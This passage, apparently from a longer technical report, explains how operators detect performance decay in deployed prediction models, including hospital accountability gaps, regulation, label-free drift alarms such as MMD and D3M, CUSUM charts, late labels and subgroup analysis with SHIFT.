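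The public knows about the case because someone gave the internal report to a journalist. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, covers it in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which is a copy of Heath's article. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that incident records depend heavily on news coverage. Such records will therefore contain few failures that companies found and fixed in private, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often models fail.

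### Whose job is it?

On paper, hospitals usually make several people or groups responsible for evaluating predictive AI. In the 2024 survey, 74% of those using it said that more than one person or group was accountable, and a quarter named four. Two thirds had a committee to evaluate it. Only 3% said that none of the listed groups was accountable.

Owens and colleagues got a very different picture from the people they interviewed. They describe a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions work on a model but none takes on the job of looking after it. One computer scientist thought that researchers who build models should not have to make sure the models work well in a hospital, and that hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed to do it. He or she concluded that the job might need a new, well-paid role, because nobody in the present process was a natural fit. Another said that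 IT staff were too busy keeping existing systems running to recalibrate models.

Doctors and nurses often become the last safeguard against a model's failures by default. A legal expert compared this to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Clinicians can notice a sudden flood of alarms, as Michigan's nurses did in 2020, but they are badly placed to notice a model that fails a small group of patients. One nurse may see it fail such a patient, and a colleague may see the same failure months later, but each will probably think it a one-off unless someone collects the reports.

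Staff turnover makes this worse. One interviewee described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the systems with them.

These accounts are compatible with the survey. A committee can be accountable for evaluating models even if no one has the time, data or authority to check them each week. When four groups are accountable, each may assume that another is doing the checking. The survey did not ask who would receive an alert or who could switch a model off, and those answers would be better evidence of whether a hospital is likely to notice a failure and act on it.

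Owens and colleagues go further and argue that institutions benefit from not knowing, because a hospital that never measures a model's harm is less likely to have to answer for it. That incentive is plausible, but their interviews better support a simpler one, the fear of falling behind competitors. Participants said that people in the field knew about drift and bias but put them aside for this reason. None of the quoted participants described a hospital that avoided monitoring to escape liability, though few people would admit to that. The researchers interviewed 21 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so the study can show how responsibility gets lost but not how many hospitals this happens in.

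Rao and colleagues found similar uncertainty outside healthcare. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for staff of US federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for a mixed group. Two reviewers then sorted the statements they had collected by what an operator might monitor: whether the system still does its job, whether the service is running, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wide effects on society. It remained unclear who monitors these things and who should repair a fault once someone finds it.

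One reason is that no single party sees the whole system. A provider can inspect the model but may not know what customers use it for. An operator can see how people use the model but often cannot see its training data or inner workings, and may not be told when the model changes. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. Sharing records would help, but they can contain private conversations or trade secrets, and participants saw little incentive for companies to report their own failures.

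Participants also lacked agreed standards for what to measure, a baseline to compare it with, and a threshold for action. How people interact with AI systems came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Rao and colleagues collected opinions from people already interested in monitoring, so their report is a good guide to the problems such people face but not to how common each problem is.

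### What the law asks of providers and operators

Laws require some of this monitoring, much of it from providers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Operators must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents to the provider. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so whether they are binding depends on the current timetable.

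In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. It had authorised more than 1,451 such devices by the end of 2025 (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*). The FDA scrutinises devices mostly before they go on sale. After that, long-standing rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report some malfunctions.

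These reporting rules suit a device that breaks visibly. If a risk score slowly loses its calibration and a patient dies, staff may have no reason to suspect the score, because the patient was already ill and a doctor made the decision. The FDA has also introduced plans in which a manufacturer describes changes to a model in advance. Conteh and colleagues see these as a move towards continuous performance checks, but still count weak oversight after release among the four main gaps in US rules. No single agency is responsible for a hospital model throughout its life, and Owens and colleagues note that the FDA has limited authority over much of the AI that hospitals use.

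In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance telling banks to monitor their own models continually, compare forecasts with actual outcomes, and have people who had not built a model check it. The guidance was not a law, and supervisors can revise such documents without new legislation, but banks had to expect examiners to ask about it.

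One person Owens and colleagues interviewed wanted hospitals to treat AI as they treat laboratory tests. Under US rules, a hospital laboratory must confirm that a test works locally, even if the FDA has already approved it. The laboratory must also appoint a director who is responsible for this, and it is inspected. The same arrangement for AI would give each hospital one person to call when a model seems wrong. It would not guarantee that anyone notices a failure, though, since another interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months.

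## Which alarms work when the right answers arrive late or never?

Until the labels for today's patients arrive, any alarm on a risk score has to work from the inputs and the model's outputs. A hospital laboratory can check its equipment at any time by running a sample whose contents it already knows, but the operator of a risk score has no such sample for today's patients.

Some failures don't show up in either. Suppose half of a lender's applicants rent, and its model predicts that renters will default and owners will repay.

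| | Renters who default | Owners who default | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| This year | 40% | 30% | 55% |

The applications and predictions look the same in both years, so an alarm computed from them is equally likely to go off in either. If the lender sets it to give a false alarm in 5% of good years, it will also go off in only 5% of bad ones, no matter how sophisticated the method is or how many applications there are.

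Every alarm that works without labels depends on an assumption about how the data changes. The usual assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the mix of inputs changes while p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. Unlabelled data can't confirm this, so operators have to judge whether it holds from what they know about their field.

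### Comparing old data with new

Credit-risk teams have long used the population stability index (PSI). It sorts an input into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old share of bin i and qᵢ is the new one. If the shares of applicants in three income bands move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the bands contribute 0.022, 0 and 0.041, for a PSI of 0.063. By rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 counts as stable, so the team would do nothing, although the top band's share has grown by half. The 0.1 threshold has no fixed relation to a model's accuracy and isn't adjusted for sample size. With ten bins and 100 cases in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

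The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits inputs that are numbers, such as age. For every value z, it compares the share of old cases at or below z with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap:

Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of last year's patients were under 60 and 52% of this year's are, Z is at least 0.12. With 100 patients in each period, a Z of up to about 0.19 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, that threshold drops to about 0.06.

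This test handles one input at a time. A team that tests 50 unchanged inputs at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms per round. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these by raising an alarm only when an input's p-value is below 0.05/50, or 0.001. But age and blood pressure can each keep the same distribution while the link between them disappears, and separate tests would miss that.

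Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It needs a measure of similarity κ, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is near zero. Gao and colleagues compare chatbots' answers in the same way but with a different measure of similarity, and the same repeated shuffling shows whether a larger value could be due to chance. The calculation grows quickly with the number of cases, since 10,000 cases form about 50 million pairs.

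An operator can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. It learns from half of the data and guesses on the other half. If old and new cases are alike, it will be right about 50% of the time. To be significantly better than chance, it would need to get about 59% right on 100 test cases, but only 50.8% on 10,000. The classifier also picks out the cases that look most typical of the new data, so an engineer can inspect those first.

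All these methods require someone to decide what to compare, which is hard for text because it might change in tone, length or subject. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) treats monitoring as a game in which the monitor bets on how new texts will differ from old ones, and revises its bets as texts arrive. If nothing has changed, it can't expect to win, so growing winnings are evidence of a shift. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI that writes up medical visits, such monitors detected shifts sooner than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. The proof that they control false alarms holds only as the sample of normal data grows large.

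### Significant but harmless

A significance test measures how sure one can be that two samples differ, which depends on their size as well as on the difference. For the income bands, where the PSI was 0.063, a standard chi-squared test with 100 applicants in each period gives a p-value of 0.21, which would not raise an alarm. With 1,000 applicants in each period and the same shares, the p-value is about two in ten million.

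Now suppose the shares barely move, from 50/30/20 to 49/30/21. The PSI is only 0.0007, but a lender with 100,000 applicants in each period would still get a p-value of about three in 100 million. Two months of real data are never exactly alike, so an operator with enough data will find a statistically significant difference almost every time it checks.

Statistical tests can detect changes in data that don't reduce a model's accuracy. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports two examples. The first is in MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random into training and test sets. The tests found that the two sets differed, notably in the sixes (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), which tilt slightly to the right in the training set, but the difference did not reduce a model's accuracy. In the second example, a model was trained on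 photographs of objects from one side and then tested on photographs of the same objects from the other side. The tests correctly detected the change, but the model was as accurate as before.

Their main experiment is a useful early comparison of methods. They altered sets of small pictures of digits and everyday objects in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing one class, and counted how often each method detected the change.

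| What the method compares | 100 new pictures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The model's predicted probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Old and new pictures, with a trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Compressed pictures, with MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The best method was also among the simplest, because it ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on probabilities the model had already produced. It detected small alterations only 54% of the time even with 10,000 pictures, but it detected large ones just as often with only 20.

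Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to check whether a detected change is harmful. An expert labels the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the operator tests the model on those. This required labels for only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the cases. Because the labeled cases are the most unusual ones, the test may exaggerate the average harm.

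### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators mostly want to know whether the model still works, and some methods try to estimate that directly. The easiest case is a pure prevalence shift, in which sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If f is the share of people the test flags, the prevalence must be

π = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the earlier test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, flags 114 people in 1,000, the estimated prevalence is (0.114 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 2%. Its precision is then about 14%, which the operator can estimate without any labels. The prevalence estimate is rough, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 people. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of equations to solve.

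The formula gives badly wrong results if something else has changed. When new X-ray software in Aberdeen roughly trebled the share of women whom the Mia system recalled, the formula would have shown a large, false increase in breast cancer.

Importance weighting estimates a model's accuracy under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and right answers does not. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 80% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%, its expected accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%. Most models have many inputs, so the method weights each old labelled case by how much more or less common such cases have become. It can't estimate accuracy for kinds of case that the old data do not contain.

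Operators can also estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If a model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 75%, it should be right about 75% of the time. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, so operators first need to correct the probabilities using labelled data from before deployment. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant. Another subtracts the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A third sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If a model was 85% accurate on the labelled data and only 70% of new cases exceed its threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

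In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections on three image-classification tasks under 197 shifts. Seven of the shifts were real collections of skin photographs from other institutions, and the rest were artificial corruptions. They also tried a separate correction for each predicted class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

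| Correction | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points), same correction for every class | Average error, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Subtracting the gap | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Threshold | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Temperature scaling, then threshold | 4.5 | 2.9 |

An estimate that is off by about 3 points can still reveal a collapse in accuracy. The errors were larger for other measures, averaging 6 points for the AUROC and 14 for the F1 score even with separate corrections. The AUROC fell by 2 to 5 points in three of the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, so an estimator with that average error could not have confirmed those declines. When the test pictures came only from the two rarest classes, the accuracy estimates were off by nearly 22 points.

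When a deployed model is confidently wrong about new cases, its confidence is a misleading guide to its performance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model. It combines the two models' predictions into substitute labels and estimates performance from how often the deployed model agrees with them. This gave better estimates than methods that use only the deployed model's outputs. It should help most when the two models make different mistakes, because comparing them cannot reveal an error they share.

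### Alarms based on disagreement

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. The training data probably determined any answer they all share, but when they disagree, the deployed model's answer is partly due to chance. If disagreement rises on new cases, those cases may fall outside what the deployed model learned.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a three-stage alarm called D3M.

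1. The operator trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The average over that range gives the model's official prediction.
2. The operator draws a batch of m normal cases that the network did not train on, and samples K alternative sets of predictions for the batch. The disagreement rate of a set is the share of cases on which it differs from the official predictions. D3M records the highest rate among the K sets, then repeats the whole step with many other batches.
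3. After release, D3M calculates the same highest rate for each batch of new cases. The alarm goes off if that rate is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded ones, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

In symbols, the highest rate for a batch is

φ = max over k of (1/m) × Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

where ȳᵢ is the official prediction for case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the one in alternative set k. Suppose that 95% of normal batches of 50 have a highest rate below 24%. If the alternatives in this week's batch include a set that differs on 16 of the 50 cases, the rate is 32% and the alarm goes off. The operator needs neither labels nor the original training data, which privacy rules may forbid it to keep.

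Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version that searches through every model fitting the training data well. The proofs cover two-class problems in which the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, so concept drift is outside them. When a shift does not increase the possible disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(d − n·ε₀²))

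Here n is the number of training cases, d measures how flexible the family of models is, and ε₀ is a safety margin. With enough training data, the second term is close to zero.

The other guarantee concerns how many new cases the method needs to detect a harmful shift. That number grows roughly with 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest possible rise in disagreement and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. For a rise of 30 percentage points, a model with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many cases as one with a 5% error rate. The method fails if the alternatives already disagreed as much on the old data as they do on the new. The alarm then detects a harmful shift about as often as it gives a false alarm, no matter how many cases arrive. A more accurate model makes this failure less likely. The practical version of D3M samples alternatives instead of searching through all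 of them, so it only approximates the method in the proofs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to do worse on the new data. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 50 new cases and α set at 10%.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, everyday objects | Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
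| Distribution of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned measure of similarity | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier alarm based on disagreement, needs the training data and extra training at every check. The methods differed most on the pictures of everyday objects. The new pictures looked so much like the old ones that two of the methods detected the change less often than the accepted rate of false alarms, but the two disagreement methods, Detectron and D3M, still detected that the model was performing worse. On the heart data, D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points, and the old-versus-new classifier did much better.

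They also used hospital records to predict whether patients in general medicine would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the following years, and D3M rarely went off, giving fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with growing shares of older patients. Its performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change, which was too obvious to show whether D3M is also better at detecting harmful shifts.

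### Chest X-rays at the start of the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model built to detect 14 kinds of finding. COVID-19 changed the X-rays in ways obvious to radiologists, and fewer people came in with other illnesses.

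The model's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. An MMD test comparing 500 images from each of two periods did raise an alarm, after a delay, and raised another when the wave ended. The test combined a compressed version of each image with the model's outputs.

The alarm may have been justified even though the AUROC was stable. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not measure whether the model was useful for the new patients. The labels also came from a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote those reports.

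Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by adding extra patients of one kind to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected the shift with an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed an extra 30% for patients over 65. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that such an alarm might protect some groups of patients better than others. The test also worked much better on large samples. With 500 images, it detected none of the increases in men that they tried, up to 50%. It detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but a small hospital might need months to take that many chest X-rays.

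*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed in a more controlled way that an alarm can detect a real change that doesn't affect the model's answers. The last step of the chest X-ray models in the study computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 internal numbers. Because there are so many more internal numbers than outputs, one can change the internal numbers in ways that cancel out in every sum. In six tests of this kind, no output changed and an alarm on the outputs never went off, but an MMD alarm on the internal numbers went off every time.

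In two further models, raising all the outputs by a constant made the probabilities less accurate. Here the output alarm went off for all four of the larger increases, but the alarm on the internal numbers did not go off for any of them.

They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the brightness. The internal alarm went off in 97% of tests and the output alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

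Badea and colleagues found that the best signal for predicting the damage depended on how they measured it. When they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the shift in the average predicted probability worked best, with less than half the error of a baseline that always guesses the average damage. When they used the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, the same signal did 63% worse than that baseline, while an MMD test on the internal numbers did 43% better. An operator therefore has to decide whether ranking or calibration matters more before choosing an alarm. The alterations were artificial, and the two main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 they had set in advance.

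### A trial run in two British hospital trusts

Hospitals that buy AI from several companies need monitoring that works with all of the products. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested such monitoring on two commercial chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. They ran stored X-rays through the products, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. The monitoring software processed the images locally and shared only summaries. It tracked unusual images, the share of X-rays in which each product reported each finding, and how often human readers accepted a product's results.

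It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust as unusual. That number means little by itself, because the researchers set the threshold in a way that would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection. But about 90% of the flagged images had a real problem, most often a badly positioned patient, which staff can correct.

The outputs were mostly stable. A chart for each finding compared the number of times the product reported it with the number expected from patients' ages and sexes, and gave a signal if the odds of a report seemed to have doubled or halved. Four signals appeared across the two products, although neither company had updated its software. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false signal, so 80 charts would produce about four by chance.

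At the second trust, readers accepted the AI's results more often over time, from about 70% at the start to about 83% by the tenth session, according to the fitted model. There was no such trend at the first trust. The readers at the second trust may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have stopped checking. Luis and colleagues did not have the correct answers for the X-rays, so they could not tell which.

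For the same reason, the study shows that a hospital can run such a service, but not that its alarms are right. The researchers also lost the second trust's records of images and outputs, because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before they had extracted it. A hospital that wants to trace a slow decline would need to keep such records far longer.

### Should an alarm go off for any drift, or only for harm?

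Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor for drift of any kind, even when measured performance looks fine, partly because drift can invalidate the measurement. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff check it every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once the mix of patients. They measure an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. A drift alarm would prompt them to change the sample. Hospitals with slow or expensive labels can also use the alarm to decide when labels are worth paying for.

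Nguyen and colleagues want alarms only for changes that make the model worse, since needless alarms interrupt the service. Their null hypothesis in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is that the model's average loss has not risen excessively above its level at release. A good alarm limits the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis and, within that limit, goes off as soon as possible after an excessive rise.

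The choice between a drift alarm and a harm alarm depends on how the consequences of missing harmful drift compare with those of needless alarms, as an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that, out of 100 weeks, 4 have harmful drift, 30 have harmless drift and 66 have none. Each alarm goes off by mistake in 5% of the weeks without drift. The drift alarm detects 90% of all drift, harmful or harmless. The harm alarm detects only 60% of harmful drift, because harm is difficult to estimate, and goes off in 10% of the weeks with harmless drift.

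| | Drift alarm | Harm alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in weeks without drift | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Alarms in weeks with harmless drift | 27 | 3 |
| Alarms in weeks with harmful drift | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Harmful weeks missed | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The drift alarm goes off about 34 times and the harm alarm about 9 times. The 25 extra alarms catch 1.2 more harmful weeks, so they are worth having if missing a harmful week is worse than doing about 21 more investigations. That may well be true for a sepsis model, but only if staff keep investigating all 34 alarms.

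*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on foundation models for tables of data, proposes raising an alarm only when a test for drift and a test for harm both go off. When nothing has changed, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. But the combination also can't catch more harmful shifts than the weaker test does. It misses any shift that sets off only the harm test, which the paper describes as possible but rare in practice.

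Badea and colleagues propose keeping the signals separate and attaching a different response to each, which seems to me a more sensible design than either extreme.

If a drift alarm goes off but the model's outputs haven't changed, operators should check the scanners and the data feed. Before withdrawing or recalibrating the model, they should have more evidence, such as a shift in its outputs or a sample of fresh labels.

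### Information from outside the data

Staff often need facts from outside the model's inputs and outputs to interpret an alarm. Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies that use such context in monitoring. It may describe the outside world, such as a calendar of marketing campaigns, or the technical system, such as when each data source was last updated. It may be a formal rule or map that software can check, or just a note. An engineer might set an alarm for when the share of customers with premium accounts rises or falls by more than a tenth, but such rules often exist only in chat messages or private notes.

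Context can help show what caused an alarm. In Aberdeen, a monitor that compared Mia's recall rates between the software versions recorded in the image files would have pointed to the upgrade at once.

Outside knowledge can also warn operators of changes that the inputs do not show. A lender's customers who rent might default less because the government has frozen rents, while those who own homes might default more because mortgage rates have risen. Neither change appears in the loan applications, but a loan officer who follows the news would have good reason to doubt the model before the first missed payment. The lender would still need repayment records to find out how far the model's accuracy had fallen.

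## How quickly can checks against right answers find a fall?

When the repayment records arrive, the lender can count its model's mistakes, but the count varies by chance. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases in the long run and 500 labels arrive each week, the weekly error rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so a week at 12% is not unusual.

If an operator runs a significance test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a stable model has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found in experiments that repeated tests without a correction gave far too many false alarms, while methods based on cumulative sums kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

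### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they are too large to be chance:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the error rate in week t, μ is the target, and k is an allowance for excesses too small to matter. The sum starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold h. With a target of 10%, an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 4 points, four weeks might go like this:

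| Week | Error rate | Error rate minus 11% | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 13% | 2 | 5 (alarm) |

A common rule judges each week separately and raises an alarm only at three standard deviations above the target. Here that would have required an error rate of 14%, so the rule would have raised no alarm. The running sum never drops below 0, so earlier good weeks cannot offset a later fall and hide it.

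Operators choose h and k using the average run length, the expected time until an alarm, which should be long while the model is stable and short after a fall. The chart above gives a false alarm about once every seven years with 500 labels a week, but about once every three months with 100, because the weekly error rate then varies more than twice as much. A higher h would prevent most of those false alarms but would delay detection of a real fall.

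*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated patients, measured this trade-off. It used the same formula to track the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. Partway through each of 48 runs, the researchers made the model miss more ill patients in the first group.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, of 48 | False alarms | Average delay when detected |
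|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 59 | About 1,800 patients |
| 6 | 40 | 27 | About 3,000 patients |
| 8 | 38 | 11 | About 3,400 patients |

The delays leave out the shifts that the chart never detected, which makes the strict threshold look better than it is. The errors depended heavily on the population. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A hospital that copies a threshold from elsewhere could have either problem.

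The chart can also track other measures. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses it to track calibration from predictions and outcomes alone. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) use it to track the sensitivity of a mammography model. Sensitivity is measured only on positive cases, which made up 3.4% of the images in their main dataset. A batch of 1,000 images would therefore contain about 34 positives, and a measured sensitivity of 68% would have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

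Kundu and colleagues set the target using batches of training data. A local baseline would be safer, because an unrealistically good target would make the sum rise from the first day.

### What late labels add

The alarm goes off in week four only if each week's labels arrive immediately. If they take eight weeks, it goes off in week 12. With 500 cases a week and an error rate of 13% instead of 10%, the model makes about 120 extra mistakes during the eight-week delay, and changing h or k cannot prevent them.

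Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest checking the model against an outcome that is known sooner. If a model predicts 30-day survival, the hospital can check how well the model's scores predict five-day survival. This gives a result 25 days earlier, but it would miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

Early labels can also be unrepresentative, because some outcomes are known sooner than others. If a borrower defaults in the third month of a one-year loan, the lender learns the outcome then, but it learns that a loan has been repaid only at the end of the year. The first labels for any group of loans are therefore all defaults. The lender has to wait until the whole group has labels, or compare the group with earlier ones at the same age.

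When staff act on the predictions, their treatment also changes the labels. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the chart to this case, using assumptions about how staff choose whom to treat.

Some outputs never get a label unless someone makes one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses software that writes notes on medical visits and a second AI model that judges them. It proposes that clinicians check a random sample of the notes and that the hospital keep a CUSUM chart of how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. The chart will rise if clinicians find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay level. The cause could be a change in the judge, the software or the patients.

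### Why an average hides a local fault

Many faults affect only some requests. Suppose a system succeeds on a share p of requests, and a fault lowers the success rate by d for a share f of them. The new average is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p − d) = p − f × d

If 1% of requests fall from 80% to 50% success, the average drops by 0.01 × 30, or 0.3 points. The number of scored cases needed before and after the fault to detect a drop of δ in the average is roughly

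n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, z₂ is 0.84.

| Fault | Drop in the average | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests lose 30 points | 0.3 points | 279,000 |
| 10% of requests lose 30 points | 3 points | 2,800 |
| All requests lose 5 points | 5 points | 1,000 |

Because δ is squared, a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes a hundred times as many cases to find. A reviewer spending one minute per case would need more than four years of full-time work to score both groups of 279,000. Anthropic's misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests, so its effect on the average across all requests was diluted.

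The same fault is easy to find if the operator compares only the affected requests. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 of them from before the fall and 36 from after. If they make up 1% of traffic, the operator has to score about 3,600 requests from each period to get that many, or just 36 from each if it can identify the affected requests before scoring.

An operator who does not know where the fault lies could divide the traffic into 100 equal parts, for example by server, and test each one. After a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, each part would need about 85 cases before and 85 after, or 8,500 before and 8,500 after in total. 8,500 is still about a thirtieth of 279,000. But this works only if someone recorded which server handled each request, and if the division separates the faulty traffic from the rest.

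### Finding the groups that decay most

Often nobody knows where to draw those lines. SHIFT, the method that *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes, searches for the affected group and then for the inputs that might explain the decay. For any group A, it splits the rise in errors into two parts:

rise in A = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A]

Z₀ and Z₁ are the model's expected errors for a given input under the old and the new conditions, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and the new cases. The part in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the rest is the effect of concept drift.

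Suppose 80% of patients used to be mild cases and 20% severe. The model got 5% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases wrong, so its overall error rate was 8%. Now half the cases are severe, which alone would raise the overall rate to 12.5%. The model also now gets 30% of severe cases wrong, which brings the overall rate to 17.5%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the rise and concept drift for 5.

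The procedure has four steps.

1. The operator chooses the smallest group worth worrying about, as a share ε of all cases, and the largest rise in errors it will tolerate, τ.
2. SHIFT splits the labelled old and new cases into two parts. On one part, it trains models to predict where errors have risen most, which gives a candidate group.
3. On the other part, it tests whether errors in that group rose by more than τ, once for covariate shift and once for concept drift. This takes fresh data, because the worst-looking of many possible groups will look bad partly by chance.
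4. If a test is positive, SHIFT tests whether a change in one input, or a few, could account for the rise in every group to within τ. It flags the inputs for which it cannot rule this out.

The last step lists possible explanations for the fall but does not establish which are correct. With little data, SHIFT can rule out few of them, so the list will be long.

SHIFT detected concept drift 56% of the time in simulations with 8,000 old and 8,000 new cases, where only one subgroup had changed. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy detected it 6% of the time. For covariate shift, the figures were 94% and 46%.

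In a test on real records, a model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy at a hospital that serves poorer patients. SHIFT found that accuracy had dropped by 15.4 points in a group making up 42% of the patients there, which implies that the other 58% had lost nothing on average. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as the most likely explanation, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

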